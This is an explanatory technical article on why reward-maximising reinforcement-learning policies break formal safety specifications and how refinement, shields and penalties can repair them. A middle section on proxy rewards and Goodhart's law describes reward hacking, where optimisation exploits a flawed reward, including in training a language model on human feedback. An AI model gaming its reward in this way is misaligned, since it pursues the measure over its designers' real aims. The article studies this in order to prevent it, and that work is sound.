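# Why reward-maximising policies often violate formal safety specifications, and how refinement can repair them

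## Policies, returns and safety specifications

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles and other physical systems, especially where the desired behaviour is hard to program by hand but easy to reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each state of the system. Today this rule is usually a neural network. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that optimising reward from experience gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller.

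A safety specification is a precise, checkable statement of what must never happen while the policy runs, or a limit on how often it may happen. The languages for writing these statements come from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that systems behave correctly. When a trained policy violates its specification, engineers can try to change it just enough to remove the violation without altering the rest of its behaviour. Researchers call this refinement or repair, and have tried it mostly on small simulated control tasks.

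### The decision process and its objective

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a set $S_0$ of permitted starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In cart-pole, a standard test problem, the state is the position and speed of a cart and the angle and angular speed of a pole standing on it. The two actions push the cart left or right.

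A policy $\pi$ gives each state an action, or a probability for each action. Once the starting distribution and the transition probabilities are fixed, a policy determines a probability distribution over whole runs, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted, and training aims at the policy with the highest expected return:

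$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward earned at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ controls how much future rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A policy is optimal if it maximises the expected discounted return. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) note in *RECREG* that some optimal policy is always memoryless, meaning that it chooses actions based only on the current state. This no longer holds for some safety specifications.

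### Three forms of safety specification

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats a specification as a set of allowed runs. A specification is a safety specification if every run outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into an allowed run. Goodall and Belardinelli call such a beginning a bad prefix. The definition captures the idea that something bad should never happen. It excludes requirements such as "the robot eventually reaches the door", because after any finite run the robot might still get there.

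The simplest form of safety specification is "never enter this set of states". If $U$ is the set of unsafe states, every state of every run must lie outside $U$. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level should never fall below 1 litre.

Many systems are too random for a policy to guarantee that it never enters $U$, so the specification instead allows it to enter $U$ with probability at most $p$. For instance, a drone might be allowed to touch a wall on at most one flight in 1,000. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) stress in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such a bound applies to the whole tree of possible runs, while an observer sees only one path through it. In their example, a small MDP sends each run to one of two states with equal probability, and each state has one action that leads to disaster and one that does not. Under a limit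 of 0.5, a policy may take the disastrous action in either state but not in both, because that would make disaster certain. Whether the action is acceptable in one state therefore depends on what the policy would have done in the other, which the run never visited.

A specification can also be a rule about the order of events. Alshiekh and colleagues' example is that a valve, once opened, stays open for at least three seconds. Linear temporal logic is a common language for such rules. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: $X$ for "at the next step", $G$ for "at every step from now on", $F$ for "at some later step", and $U$ for "until". If the controller acts once a second, the valve rule becomes

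$$G\,(\text{opened} \rightarrow (X\,\text{open} \wedge XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open}))$$

In words: at every step, if the valve has just opened, it is open at each of the next three steps.

A memoryless policy can fail here. If the state records only that the valve is open, and not for how long, the policy can't tell when it may close the valve. Goodall and Belardinelli solve this by running a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of modes, alongside the MDP. The automaton's mode changes as events occur, and certain modes mark the rule as broken. For the valve, the mode counts the seconds since opening. Each state of the enlarged process pairs the original state with the automaton's current mode. This makes the state space larger, but it reduces the rule about order to "never enter a pair whose mode marks a violation", so methods built for forbidden states can be applied.

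These forms can also be combined. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety as satisfying a temporal-logic formula with at least a threshold probability, under the worst transition probabilities the model allows.

### An average beside a claim about every start

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, write the objective and the specification as one problem, for systems without chance in their transitions. With $\tau(s_0, \pi)$ for the run that policy $\pi$ produces from start $s_0$, and $G(\tau)$ for its return (no relation to the temporal operator), the problem is

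$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[G(\tau(s_0, \pi))\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \tau(s_0, \pi)\ \text{never enters}\ U,\quad \text{for every } s_0 \in S_0$$

Where transitions are random, Goodall and Belardinelli replace the second line with a probability bound:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{the run from } s_0 \text{ enters } U) \le p,\quad \text{for every } s_0 \in S_0$$

The objective is an average, so a good run can offset a bad one, and a large reward can offset a penalty within a single run. The specification allows no such offsets. If a policy fails from one start in a million, the failure shifts the average by at most a millionth of the gap between the best and worst returns, but the claim that the policy is safe from every start is false. In a continuous state space, a single start has no weight in the average. The probability bound allows some chance of violation,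 but it applies to each start separately and counts a violation the same regardless of when it occurs or how much reward the run had already earned.

*Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) gives a toy example of a policy that maximises return but violates its safety specification. An agent moves left or up on a grid. It starts at the right-hand end of either the upper or the lower row, and its goal is at the left-hand end of the upper row. Most squares carry a reward of −1, and the specification forbids any square with a lower reward. From the upper start, the best route runs straight along the row and is safe. From the lower start, the route the paper gives as optimal runs along the lower row and enters a forbidden square on the first move. This route can be optimal only if better rewards further along the row make up for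 that square.

That lower start is a counterexample, meaning a permitted starting condition from which the policy violates the specification. Boetius and Leue distinguish two kinds of search for counterexamples. A falsifier reports only real counterexamples but may miss some, so the policy may still be unsafe if it finds none. A verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, the policy is proved safe for the stated model and starting conditions.

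### Policy gradients and PPO

Several repair methods reuse the machinery that trained the policy in the first place, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. PPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy network directly. In each round the current policy runs for a number of steps while the program records states, actions and rewards. For every recorded action the program estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, the amount by which that action did better or worse than the policy's average from the same state. It then moves $\theta$ along a gradient estimated from the $N$ recorded steps,

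$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

which makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so. The changed policy then gathers new data, and the cycle repeats.

It is tempting to take many gradient steps on each batch of data, but Schulman and colleagues found that this often produces destructively large changes to the policy. PPO discourages them by means of a probability ratio,

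$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

which equals 1 when the new policy gives the recorded action the same probability as the old one did. The algorithm maximises a clipped objective, the average over all recorded actions of the term

$$L_t = \begin{cases} \hat{A}_t \cdot \min(r_t,\, 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_t \ge 0 \\ \hat{A}_t \cdot \max(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

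Each case limits the ratio on one side only, at $1+\epsilon$ when the advantage is positive and at $1-\epsilon$ when it is negative, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. For example, if the old policy gave an action probability 0.5 and the action's advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.6 and is flat above that. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat once the probability drops below 0.4. If an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, neither limit applies, so the full penalty remains and the gradient still moves the probability back.

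Schulman and colleagues compared variants of a training objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, which was negative only because of one task where training ended far below the random policy. They also tried penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This scored between 0.62 and 0.74, depending on the settings.

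*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as removing the incentive to leave the interval, which only approximates a true limit on the size of an update. Clipping also doesn't ensure safety, because it keeps a policy near its predecessor, which may itself be unsafe. The advantages come from reward, and the formula doesn't include the specification, so a repair method that borrows PPO has to add it. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta do so by putting a second policy, trained on the failures, into the ratio.

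### What counts as refinement

Refinement changes a trained policy to meet a given specification while keeping as much of the policy as possible. In the grid example, it would change the action at one square, so that from the lower start the program moves up first and then follows the upper row.

Authors differ on what a repair should preserve. Boetius and Leue require the repaired policy to maintain high returns. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, want it to deviate minimally from the original policy, and Kresse and colleagues likewise want it to retain as much of the original behaviour as possible. Achieving one aim does not guarantee the other, since a repaired policy may earn the same return through different behaviour, or may act as before in nearly every state and still lose much of its return because of a change at one crucial point. The return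 loss is the original policy's expected return minus the repaired policy's, measured under the same conditions.

They also differ over when a repair is finished. Zhou and colleagues aim for a policy that a separate safety controller seldom has to override, whereas Kresse and colleagues require a proof. That proof relies on a cautious approximation of the system, so a policy that would never fail may still need repair before the proof succeeds.

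Retraining also changes the policy, but it runs the general learning process again, usually from scratch and with a new reward or new data. Kresse and colleagues object that retraining alters the policy everywhere and may introduce failures where it was safe. The boundary between repair and retraining is not sharp, since many repairs also use gradient updates, but these repairs start from the existing policy and direct the updates at known failures. Repair can also require less information. Zhou and colleagues, for example, assume access to the network's parameters but not to its original training data.

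A shield is a separate component that replaces unsafe actions while the policy runs and leaves the policy unchanged. Alshiekh and colleagues describe placing it either before the policy, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the policy, where it corrects unsafe choices. On the grid, the shield would replace "left" with "up" every time a run began at the lower start, and the policy would keep proposing "left". Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta considered using their corrected policy as a shield but decided against it, partly because overriding an action doesn't help the original policy find a more rewarding way around the danger. Zhou and colleagues add that frequent switching between a policy and a safety controller can degrade performance.

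Kresse and colleagues also object that suppressing actions that lead directly to an unsafe state can miss a decisive mistake made many steps earlier. A car going too fast to stop before an obstacle is in an irrecoverable state, meaning that no sequence of actions can avoid a violation, although none has happened yet. The objection applies to a filter that checks one step ahead, but not to the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, who compute in advance the states from which the danger can be avoided. This computation requires a model of how the system moves.

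The remaining way to end a violation is to rewrite the specification, which refinement treats as fixed. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta consider a simulated lunar lander that must not tilt beyond a set angle when it is less than 5 metres from the ground. Lowering that height to 2 metres would make some failing runs pass without changing the flight. Such a change can be right if the original limit was a mistake, but it is a decision about what safety requires, which evidence about the policy cannot settle.

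## Why a policy that maximises reward can break its specification

A trained policy may violate its specification because a violating policy earns the most reward, or because training failed to find the reward-maximising policy. If a violating policy earns the most, every safe policy earns less, and no repair method can avoid that loss. If training fell short, repair may leave the return unchanged or even raise it.

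Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta name one cause of each kind: failures too rare to lower the expected reward much, and uncertainty in the environment that training did not account for. A fuller list has five causes. Three can affect even an exactly optimal policy:

- the reward omits the forbidden event, or pays for it
- averaging hides rare failures
- discounting shrinks late failures

The other two arise in training:

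- training covers fewer conditions than the specification
- the optimisation is imperfect

### Two routes to a goal

Suppose a robot crosses a grid to a goal worth 10 points, and each step costs 1 point. A short route takes 4 steps but passes a forbidden cell, and with probability 0.01 the robot slips into it. It then pays a penalty $P$ and still reaches the goal. A long route takes 8 steps and never touches the cell. Without discounting, the expected returns are

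$$\text{short: } 10 - 4 - 0.01P = 6 - 0.01P \qquad\qquad \text{long: } 10 - 8 = 2$$

The short route is optimal whenever $P$ is below 400. For every such $P$, the optimal policy violates the specification "never enter the forbidden cell". It also violates a limit of 0.001 on the probability of entering the cell, because the short route enters it with probability 0.01. A limit of 0.01 would permit the short route.

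In general, let $\Delta G$ be the return, before penalties, that the violating policy gains over the best safe one, and let $q$ be its probability of violation. The two policies tie when $qP = \Delta G$, so the break-even penalty is

$$P^{*} = \frac{\Delta G}{q}$$

Here that threshold is 4/0.01 = 400. It depends on the length of the detour and the chance of a slip, not on how bad a slip is. An engineer might set $P$ to 100 because a slip does 100 points' worth of damage. The reward would then be accurate, but the optimal policy would still take the short route, because it would lose an average of 1 point to slips and save 4 by skipping the detour.

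### Causes that remain at the optimum

**The reward omits the property or conflicts with it.** With $P = 0$, the reward doesn't distinguish a run that touches the forbidden cell from one that doesn't, so the short route through that cell scores 4 points more than the safe one. Omission alone does not cause a violation. If the safe route were shorter, the same reward would yield a safe policy, but a change in the layout could reverse that. A conflict is worse because the policy then gains reward for the forbidden behaviour, for example if the robot earns a bonus for passing through the cell. A run can also earn full reward for completing the task while breaking a rule about how to complete it. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta found simulated lunar landings that earned more than 200 points although the craft came down too far from the landing flags.

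**Rare failures have little effect on the expected return.** The penalty is multiplied by $q$ in the expected return, so the break-even penalty grows as slips become rarer. It rises to 4,000 if the robot slips once in 1,000 runs, and to 4 million if it slips once in a million. A "never" specification forbids the short route in all these cases. The next section covers whether a large enough penalty always exists.

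A failure can also be rare because its starting condition is rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 begins at a spot from which the short route always crosses the forbidden cell. From that spot $q$ is 1, so the break-even penalty is only 4. An exactly optimal policy picks the best route from every start that has any weight in the average, so it takes the long route there as soon as $P$ exceeds 4. But a policy that wrongly takes the short route there loses very little average return, so training provides little incentive to correct it. A rare start therefore mainly makes a mistake hard to notice, and doesn't make the violation optimal as rare bad luck can.

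**Discounting shrinks the penalty for late failures.** At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty due in 500 steps counts for $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066, of its face value, so a penalty of 400 weighs about 2.6. Suppose the robot keeps working after it reaches the goal, and the short route always starts a leak that floods a protected area 500 steps later. The short route is still optimal, because it gains about 4 points now and the discounted penalty is only 2.6. If the leak followed only one time in 100, the penalty would have to exceed 60,000 before the policy avoided the short route. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same penalty of 400 would weigh about 243, and the policy would avoid a certain leak.

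### The geometry of visit frequencies

The same conflict has a geometric form when the states and actions are finite in number. For each state and action, define the discounted visit frequency of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\eta_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The expected return is then a weighted sum of these frequencies,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

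where $R(s,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the achievable frequencies form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. Each corner belongs to a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so some optimal policy always involves no randomness.

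A safety constraint removes part of the polytope, which may include the corner with the highest return. In the two-route example, suppose $P = 0$ and the robot takes the short route with probability $x$ and the long one otherwise. The polytope is then the line segment from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$. The return is $2 + 4x$ and the probability of violation is $0.01x$. Without a constraint, the optimum is the corner $x = 1$. Limiting the probability of violation to 0.001 restricts $x$ to at most 0.1, so the best permitted policy takes the short route in one run out of ten, for a return of 2.4.

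This new optimum mixes choices at random, although each original corner was a fixed choice. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) notes that constrained problems may need such mixtures, as does *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) for runs of fixed length. Both compute the optimum by linear programming over visit frequencies.

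A "never" specification doesn't require randomness. It sets the visit frequency of every unsafe state to zero, and since frequencies cannot be negative, the remaining policies form a face of the original polytope, whose corners are also corners of the polytope. In the example, the only safe point is $x = 0$. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves a matching result for systems with deterministic transitions. In these systems, an optimal safe rule for switching between an untrusted controller and a safe backup can be deterministic and depend only on the current state.

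For limits on an average cost, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger statement in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If some policy meets the limit but no reward-maximising policy does, then every optimal policy under the limit has an average cost equal to the limit. To see why, suppose an optimal policy under the limit had a lower cost. Mixing its visit frequencies with a small share of those of a reward-maximising policy would raise the return, because the return is linear in the frequencies. If the share were small enough, the cost would stay within the limit, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

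This theorem covers all memoryless policies in a finite process. Fan and colleagues caution that it applies to neural networks only if the network can represent a policy that reaches the constrained optimum. Where the theorem applies, the best policy has no safety margin. The robot that takes the short route one time in ten is exactly at the limit of 0.001, so it would violate the limit if the true chance of a slip were 0.012 instead of 0.01.

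### Pushing an imperfect reward too far

A designer who knows that the reward omits the forbidden cell can add it, but designers often don't know where the reward departs from the intended objective. Researchers call such a reward a proxy, and study how performance on the true objective changes as training continues to optimise the proxy. Their results concern the average true return, which is a weaker measure than compliance with a specification, but they explain why a reward that seems adequate early in training can later favour bad behaviour.

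Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return. This condition almost never holds over the set of all stochastic policies. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. This again follows from linearity, because if two linear functions on the polytope do not increase in the same direction, some move raises one and lowers the other.

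Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. The two-route example fails that condition. If the true penalty is $P = 1{,}000$ and the proxy sets it to 0, the true returns are −4 for the short route and 2 for the long one, but the proxy ranks the short route higher.

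These theorems show that a bad move exists, but not how often optimisation makes it. Karwowski and colleagues measured this by testing for a version of Goodhart's law, the informal rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their version, the true return first rises and then falls as the proxy is optimised harder. They generated grid worlds, grids with cliffs, random decision processes with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped processes. In each, they drew a true reward at random and blended it in steps with a second random reward to obtain a series of proxies. They then computed policies for each proxy, from nearly random to nearly optimal. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

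That percentage reflects the mix of random rewards and small environments that Karwowski and colleagues tested, so it does not estimate how often an engineer's reward will fail. They calculated the policies with a known model instead of learning them from samples, so noisy training did not cause the falls.

Their explanation follows the path of optimisation through the polytope. The path starts inside, at a random policy, and heads in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The true return rises too, as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the path hits a wall of the polytope, it turns and runs along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true return. Each further wall forces another turn that may lower the true return, and a larger angle between the two rewards makes a drop more likely.

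The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward is at most $\theta$. The optimisation stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta_{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved in the space of visit frequencies. On the right, $M R_1$ is the part of the reward vector that lies along the polytope, the only part that can affect how policies compare. In the same experiments, the rule prevented every fall but reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the size and type of environment. If the assumed $\theta$ is too small, the rule no longer protects against these falls.

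Stopping training early does not produce a policy that satisfies a "never" specification. Training starts from a policy that chooses actions at random, which has some chance of entering any forbidden cell it can reach, and a policy stopped partway may keep some of that randomness. Karwowski and colleagues also found that true return fell less when training used a shorter horizon (heavier discounting). The shorter horizon limits the harm from a wrong reward, but it also hides the late violations discussed earlier.

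*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes how a designer imagines typical behaviour and picks a proxy reward that tracks the real aim under that behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, average vehicle speed is correlated with short commutes as long as vehicles drive in the usual way. The paper calls this usual behaviour the base policy, and defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true return below that of the base policy. It reports reward hacking in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, and in training a language model on human feedback. In each, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards broke down under optimisation.

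Their remedy subtracts a penalty that grows as the new policy's visit frequencies move away from those of the base policy. This achieved a higher true return than optimising the proxy alone in every environment. Penalising differences in action probabilities instead, as is usual for language models, was harder to tune in some environments. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism for learned rewards, in which strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the data used to learn the reward, where the reward's scores are unreliable.

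Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimise against the worst true reward that still has correlation $r$ with the proxy. After rescaling both rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and the proxy to have a mean of 0, they prove that the gain in true return over the base policy is at least

$$r\,\bar{R} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \bar{R}^{2}}$$

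where $\bar{R}$ is the new policy's expected proxy reward and $\chi^2$ measures how far its visit frequencies differ from those of the base policy. In five test environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

The bound holds only if the new policy stays within the states and actions that the base policy visits, and a repair may need to leave them. If the original robot always takes the short route, it never visits the cells of the long one, so a correlation measured on its behaviour carries no information about those cells. A repair that sends the robot along the long route therefore needs to be checked directly on that route.

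Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, apply the argument to very capable systems. They prove that, under certain conditions, a reward based only on outcomes must carry an enormous amount of information about the designer's preferences before maximising it is safe. Their main assumption is that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. An extension lets a system generalise perfectly within known groups of outcomes but not between them. Real preferences have far more structure, so the theorem describes an extreme case. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, for any amount of information, optimising some proxy to some limited degree does better than an uninformed policy, but the proof gives no method for finding the proxy or the degree.

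They concede that a designer can usually patch a reward against a failure once someone has identified it, and say the difficulty is the number of possible failures. Refinement against a formal specification has a narrower aim, since it only has to remove violations of that specification. Harmful behaviour that the specification does not cover remains possible even after a perfect repair.

### Causes that arise in training

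Training conditions may differ from those the specification covers. Suppose the true penalty is 1,000 and the reward includes it in full. On the real floor, where the robot slips with probability 0.01, the short route earns −4 and the long one 2. In a simulator where that probability is 0.001, the short route earns 5. A policy that is exactly optimal in the simulator can therefore take the wrong route on the real floor.

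*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models of an environment exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, as the simulator and the real floor do. If policies may vary their behaviour over time, the paper proves that any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. It extends the result to large sets of policies that do not vary over time. Restricting policies to a finite set, which can avoid the problem for rewards, doesn't guarantee that a useful, unexploitable pair of models exists. These results again show only that reversals exist. A reversal may be tiny, and training may never reach the policies involved. The paper also derives a horizon short enough to keep such reversals below a chosen size.

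Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's tests suggest how large the effect can be. They trained policies with a penalty for violating the specification, then searched for failures while varying conditions that training had held fixed. On cart-pole, where they varied the pole's mass and length and the strength of the push, the search found 179 failures. When they retrained from scratch with the failing runs included, the search found none. On a simulated two-legged walker, the same change only reduced the failures from 45 to 41. Missing conditions therefore seem to explain the cart-pole failures but few of the walker's. The paper gives no spread for these counts, so the small difference for the walker may be noise.

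Even with the right conditions, optimisation can stop at a policy that is not optimal for its reward, for example because of sampling error. With a true penalty of 1,000 and a slip probability of 0.01, a batch of 100 runs along the short route contains no slip with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The short route then appears to earn 6, although its true value is −4. A single slip brings the batch average down to −4. Training on batches of this size can therefore swing between the routes, and a policy that settles on the short one rarely collects data about the alternative.

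The network is another source of error. All states share its parameters, so an update that improves the action in one state can change the action in another. Fan and colleagues note that this parameterisation can also create points where the gradient vanishes even though better policies exist. They add that standard constrained training methods often err on the side of caution, settling well inside the safety limit and earning less return than it allows. They tested their remedy on a single simulated navigation task.

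### The least a repair can cost

The split between causes leads to a lower bound on the return loss. Miller and colleagues define the two quantities it needs. Let $V$ be the best expected return over all policies, and $V_{\text{safe}}$ the best over policies that satisfy the specification. Let $\pi_0$ be the original policy and $\pi_1$ the repaired one. Since $\pi_1$ is safe, its return is at most $V_{\text{safe}}$, so

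$$J(\pi_0) - J(\pi_1) \;\ge\; J(\pi_0) - V_{\text{safe}} \;=\; (V - V_{\text{safe}}) - (V - J(\pi_0))$$

If the original policy is exactly optimal, $J(\pi_0) = V$ and the last bracket is zero. The loss is then at least $V - V_{\text{safe}}$, the gap between the best return and the best safe return. This bound holds for every repair method because the argument doesn't depend on how the repair works, but the reward, starting distribution and environment must be the same before and after the repair. If no safe policy exists, no repair can find one, and Miller and colleagues set the safe value to minus infinity.

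For the two routes with $P = 0$, the gap is 6 − 2 = 4, or two thirds of the original return. With $P = 300$, it is only 1, because the original policy loses an average of 3 points to penalties. A study that includes the penalty in its returns will therefore report a smaller loss from the same repair than one that measures only the task reward.

The probability limit gives a similar calculation. Reducing the chance of a violation from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the return from 6 to 2.4 when $P = 0$. That is a loss of 3.6 for a reduction of 0.009, or 400 points per unit of probability, which is the break-even penalty again. Fan and colleagues give a local version for neural networks. If a policy exceeds its cost limit by a small amount $\delta$, a step straight down the cost gradient that removes most of the excess costs, to a first approximation, up to

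$$\delta\, \frac{\langle g_r, g_c \rangle}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2}$$

in return, where $g_r$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of reward and cost. If the two gradients are perpendicular, a small correction is almost free.

A repair loses little reward when some safe policy earns almost as much as the best policy overall. This can happen when a safe route is only slightly longer: if the grid had a safe route of 5 steps, the repair would lose 1 point instead of 4. It can also happen when few starts need a correction. If one start in 100 requires a detour that loses 4 points and the rest are already safe, the average loss is 0.04. When the danger comes from chance events along a route that every run takes, as in the original example, every run has to take the detour.

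In the other situation, the original policy was not optimal. Suppose training left the robot on a 9-step route that crosses the forbidden cell, for a return of 1. Moving it to the 8-step safe route raises the return to 2. A repair that increases the expected return under unchanged conditions proves that the original policy was not optimal.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta report that their refined policies are safer and do not differ significantly in reward from the originals. If the refined policies are fully safe, the inequality implies that the best safe policy earns almost as much reward as the best policy overall, that the original policy was suboptimal, or some of both. The result therefore depends on the task and the original training as well as on the repair method. The inequality also implies that if the original policy is known to be optimal and the measured loss of reward is clearly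 smaller than the gap between the best policy and the best safe one, the repaired policy probably still violates the specification in some runs.

### Telling the causes apart

The most informative test is to run the violating policy and a safe alternative many times from the same starting state and compare their average training reward. If the violating policy earns more, further training on that reward will not remove the violation. If it earns less, either training failed to find a better policy or the training conditions were different. Repeating the comparison in the training environment distinguishes between these explanations. Several causes can be present at once, and removing one can reveal another.

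| Cause | How it shows itself in tests | What refinement can do |
|---|---|---|
| The reward omits the property or conflicts with it | The violating policy earns more than safe alternatives, and further training does not help | Remove the violation, at a loss of at least the gap if the original was optimal. Later training on the old reward may bring it back |
| Averaging hides rare failures | Ordinary test runs pass, but a directed search or a very large number of runs finds violations | Correct rare starts at little average cost. For rare chance events on a common route, every run may have to pay for a detour |
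| Discounting shrinks late failures | Violations appear only in long runs, and the safe policy wins when the returns are recomputed with a discount factor closer to 1 | Change the early action that leads to the violation, provided the test runs are long enough to reveal it |
| Training covers fewer conditions than the specification | The policy passes under training conditions and fails when masses, speeds, noise or starts change | Add the failing conditions and correct the policy there, possibly with a gain in return under those conditions |
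| The optimisation is imperfect | A safe policy earns at least as much in the training environment, or results differ widely between training runs | Remove the violation with little loss or a gain, if the update does not disturb other states |

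## Changing the reward or adding a constraint before training

An engineer whose policy violates its specification can repair that policy or train a new one with a better objective. To change the objective, the engineer can add a penalty for violations, derive a reward from a logical formula, or keep the old reward and set a separate limit on violations. The main guarantees for these options apply to the optimal policy for the new objective, which training may not find.

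### How large a penalty must be

In the two-route example, any penalty above 400 makes the safe route optimal. Working out that figure takes the length of the detour and the chance of a slip, which an engineer seldom knows before training. Miller and colleagues give a penalty that doesn't depend on them. They assume a finite number $n$ of states, deterministic transitions, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, and task rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$. The reward in every unsafe state then becomes

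$$-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

If at least one policy avoids the unsafe states completely, every optimal policy that takes a fixed action in each state also avoids them and earns the highest task return that a safe policy can.

The proof is short. A safe policy never receives the penalty, so its return is at least 0. Now take an unsafe policy that always chooses the same action in the same state. Its run starts to repeat as soon as it returns to a state it has already visited, so it must reach an unsafe state at some step $k$ smaller than $n$. Its task rewards add up to at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the penalty at step $k$ is discounted by $\gamma^k$. The return is therefore at most

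$$\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(1-\gamma^{\,k-n}\right)$$

which is negative because $k$ is smaller than $n$. Every unsafe policy of this kind thus earns less than every safe one. The penalty doesn't affect the returns of safe policies, so the best of them comes out on top.

The penalty grows quickly with the number of states. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about 273 times the largest reward for 100 states and about 2.3 million times for 1,000. For random transitions, Miller and colleagues also divide the penalty by the probability of the least likely path of $n$ steps. If some transitions have a probability of 0.01, the penalty can exceed $10^{20}$ times the largest reward with just 10 states.

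Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a different penalty for tasks without discounting, in which a run ends when it reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. If the reward for entering an unsafe state is below

$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

then the optimal policy has the lowest possible probability of ending in an unsafe state. Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest rewards for a single step, and $D$ is the longest expected run under any policy that eventually finishes. The quantity $C$, which they call controllability, measures the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the probability of a safe ending. It has to be positive. Under the definition as written, two equally safe policies would make it zero, so it is best read as the smallest difference that isn't zero.

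The theorem also covers tasks in which no policy is completely safe. In such a task, even the lowest possible probability of a violation may exceed the specification's limit.

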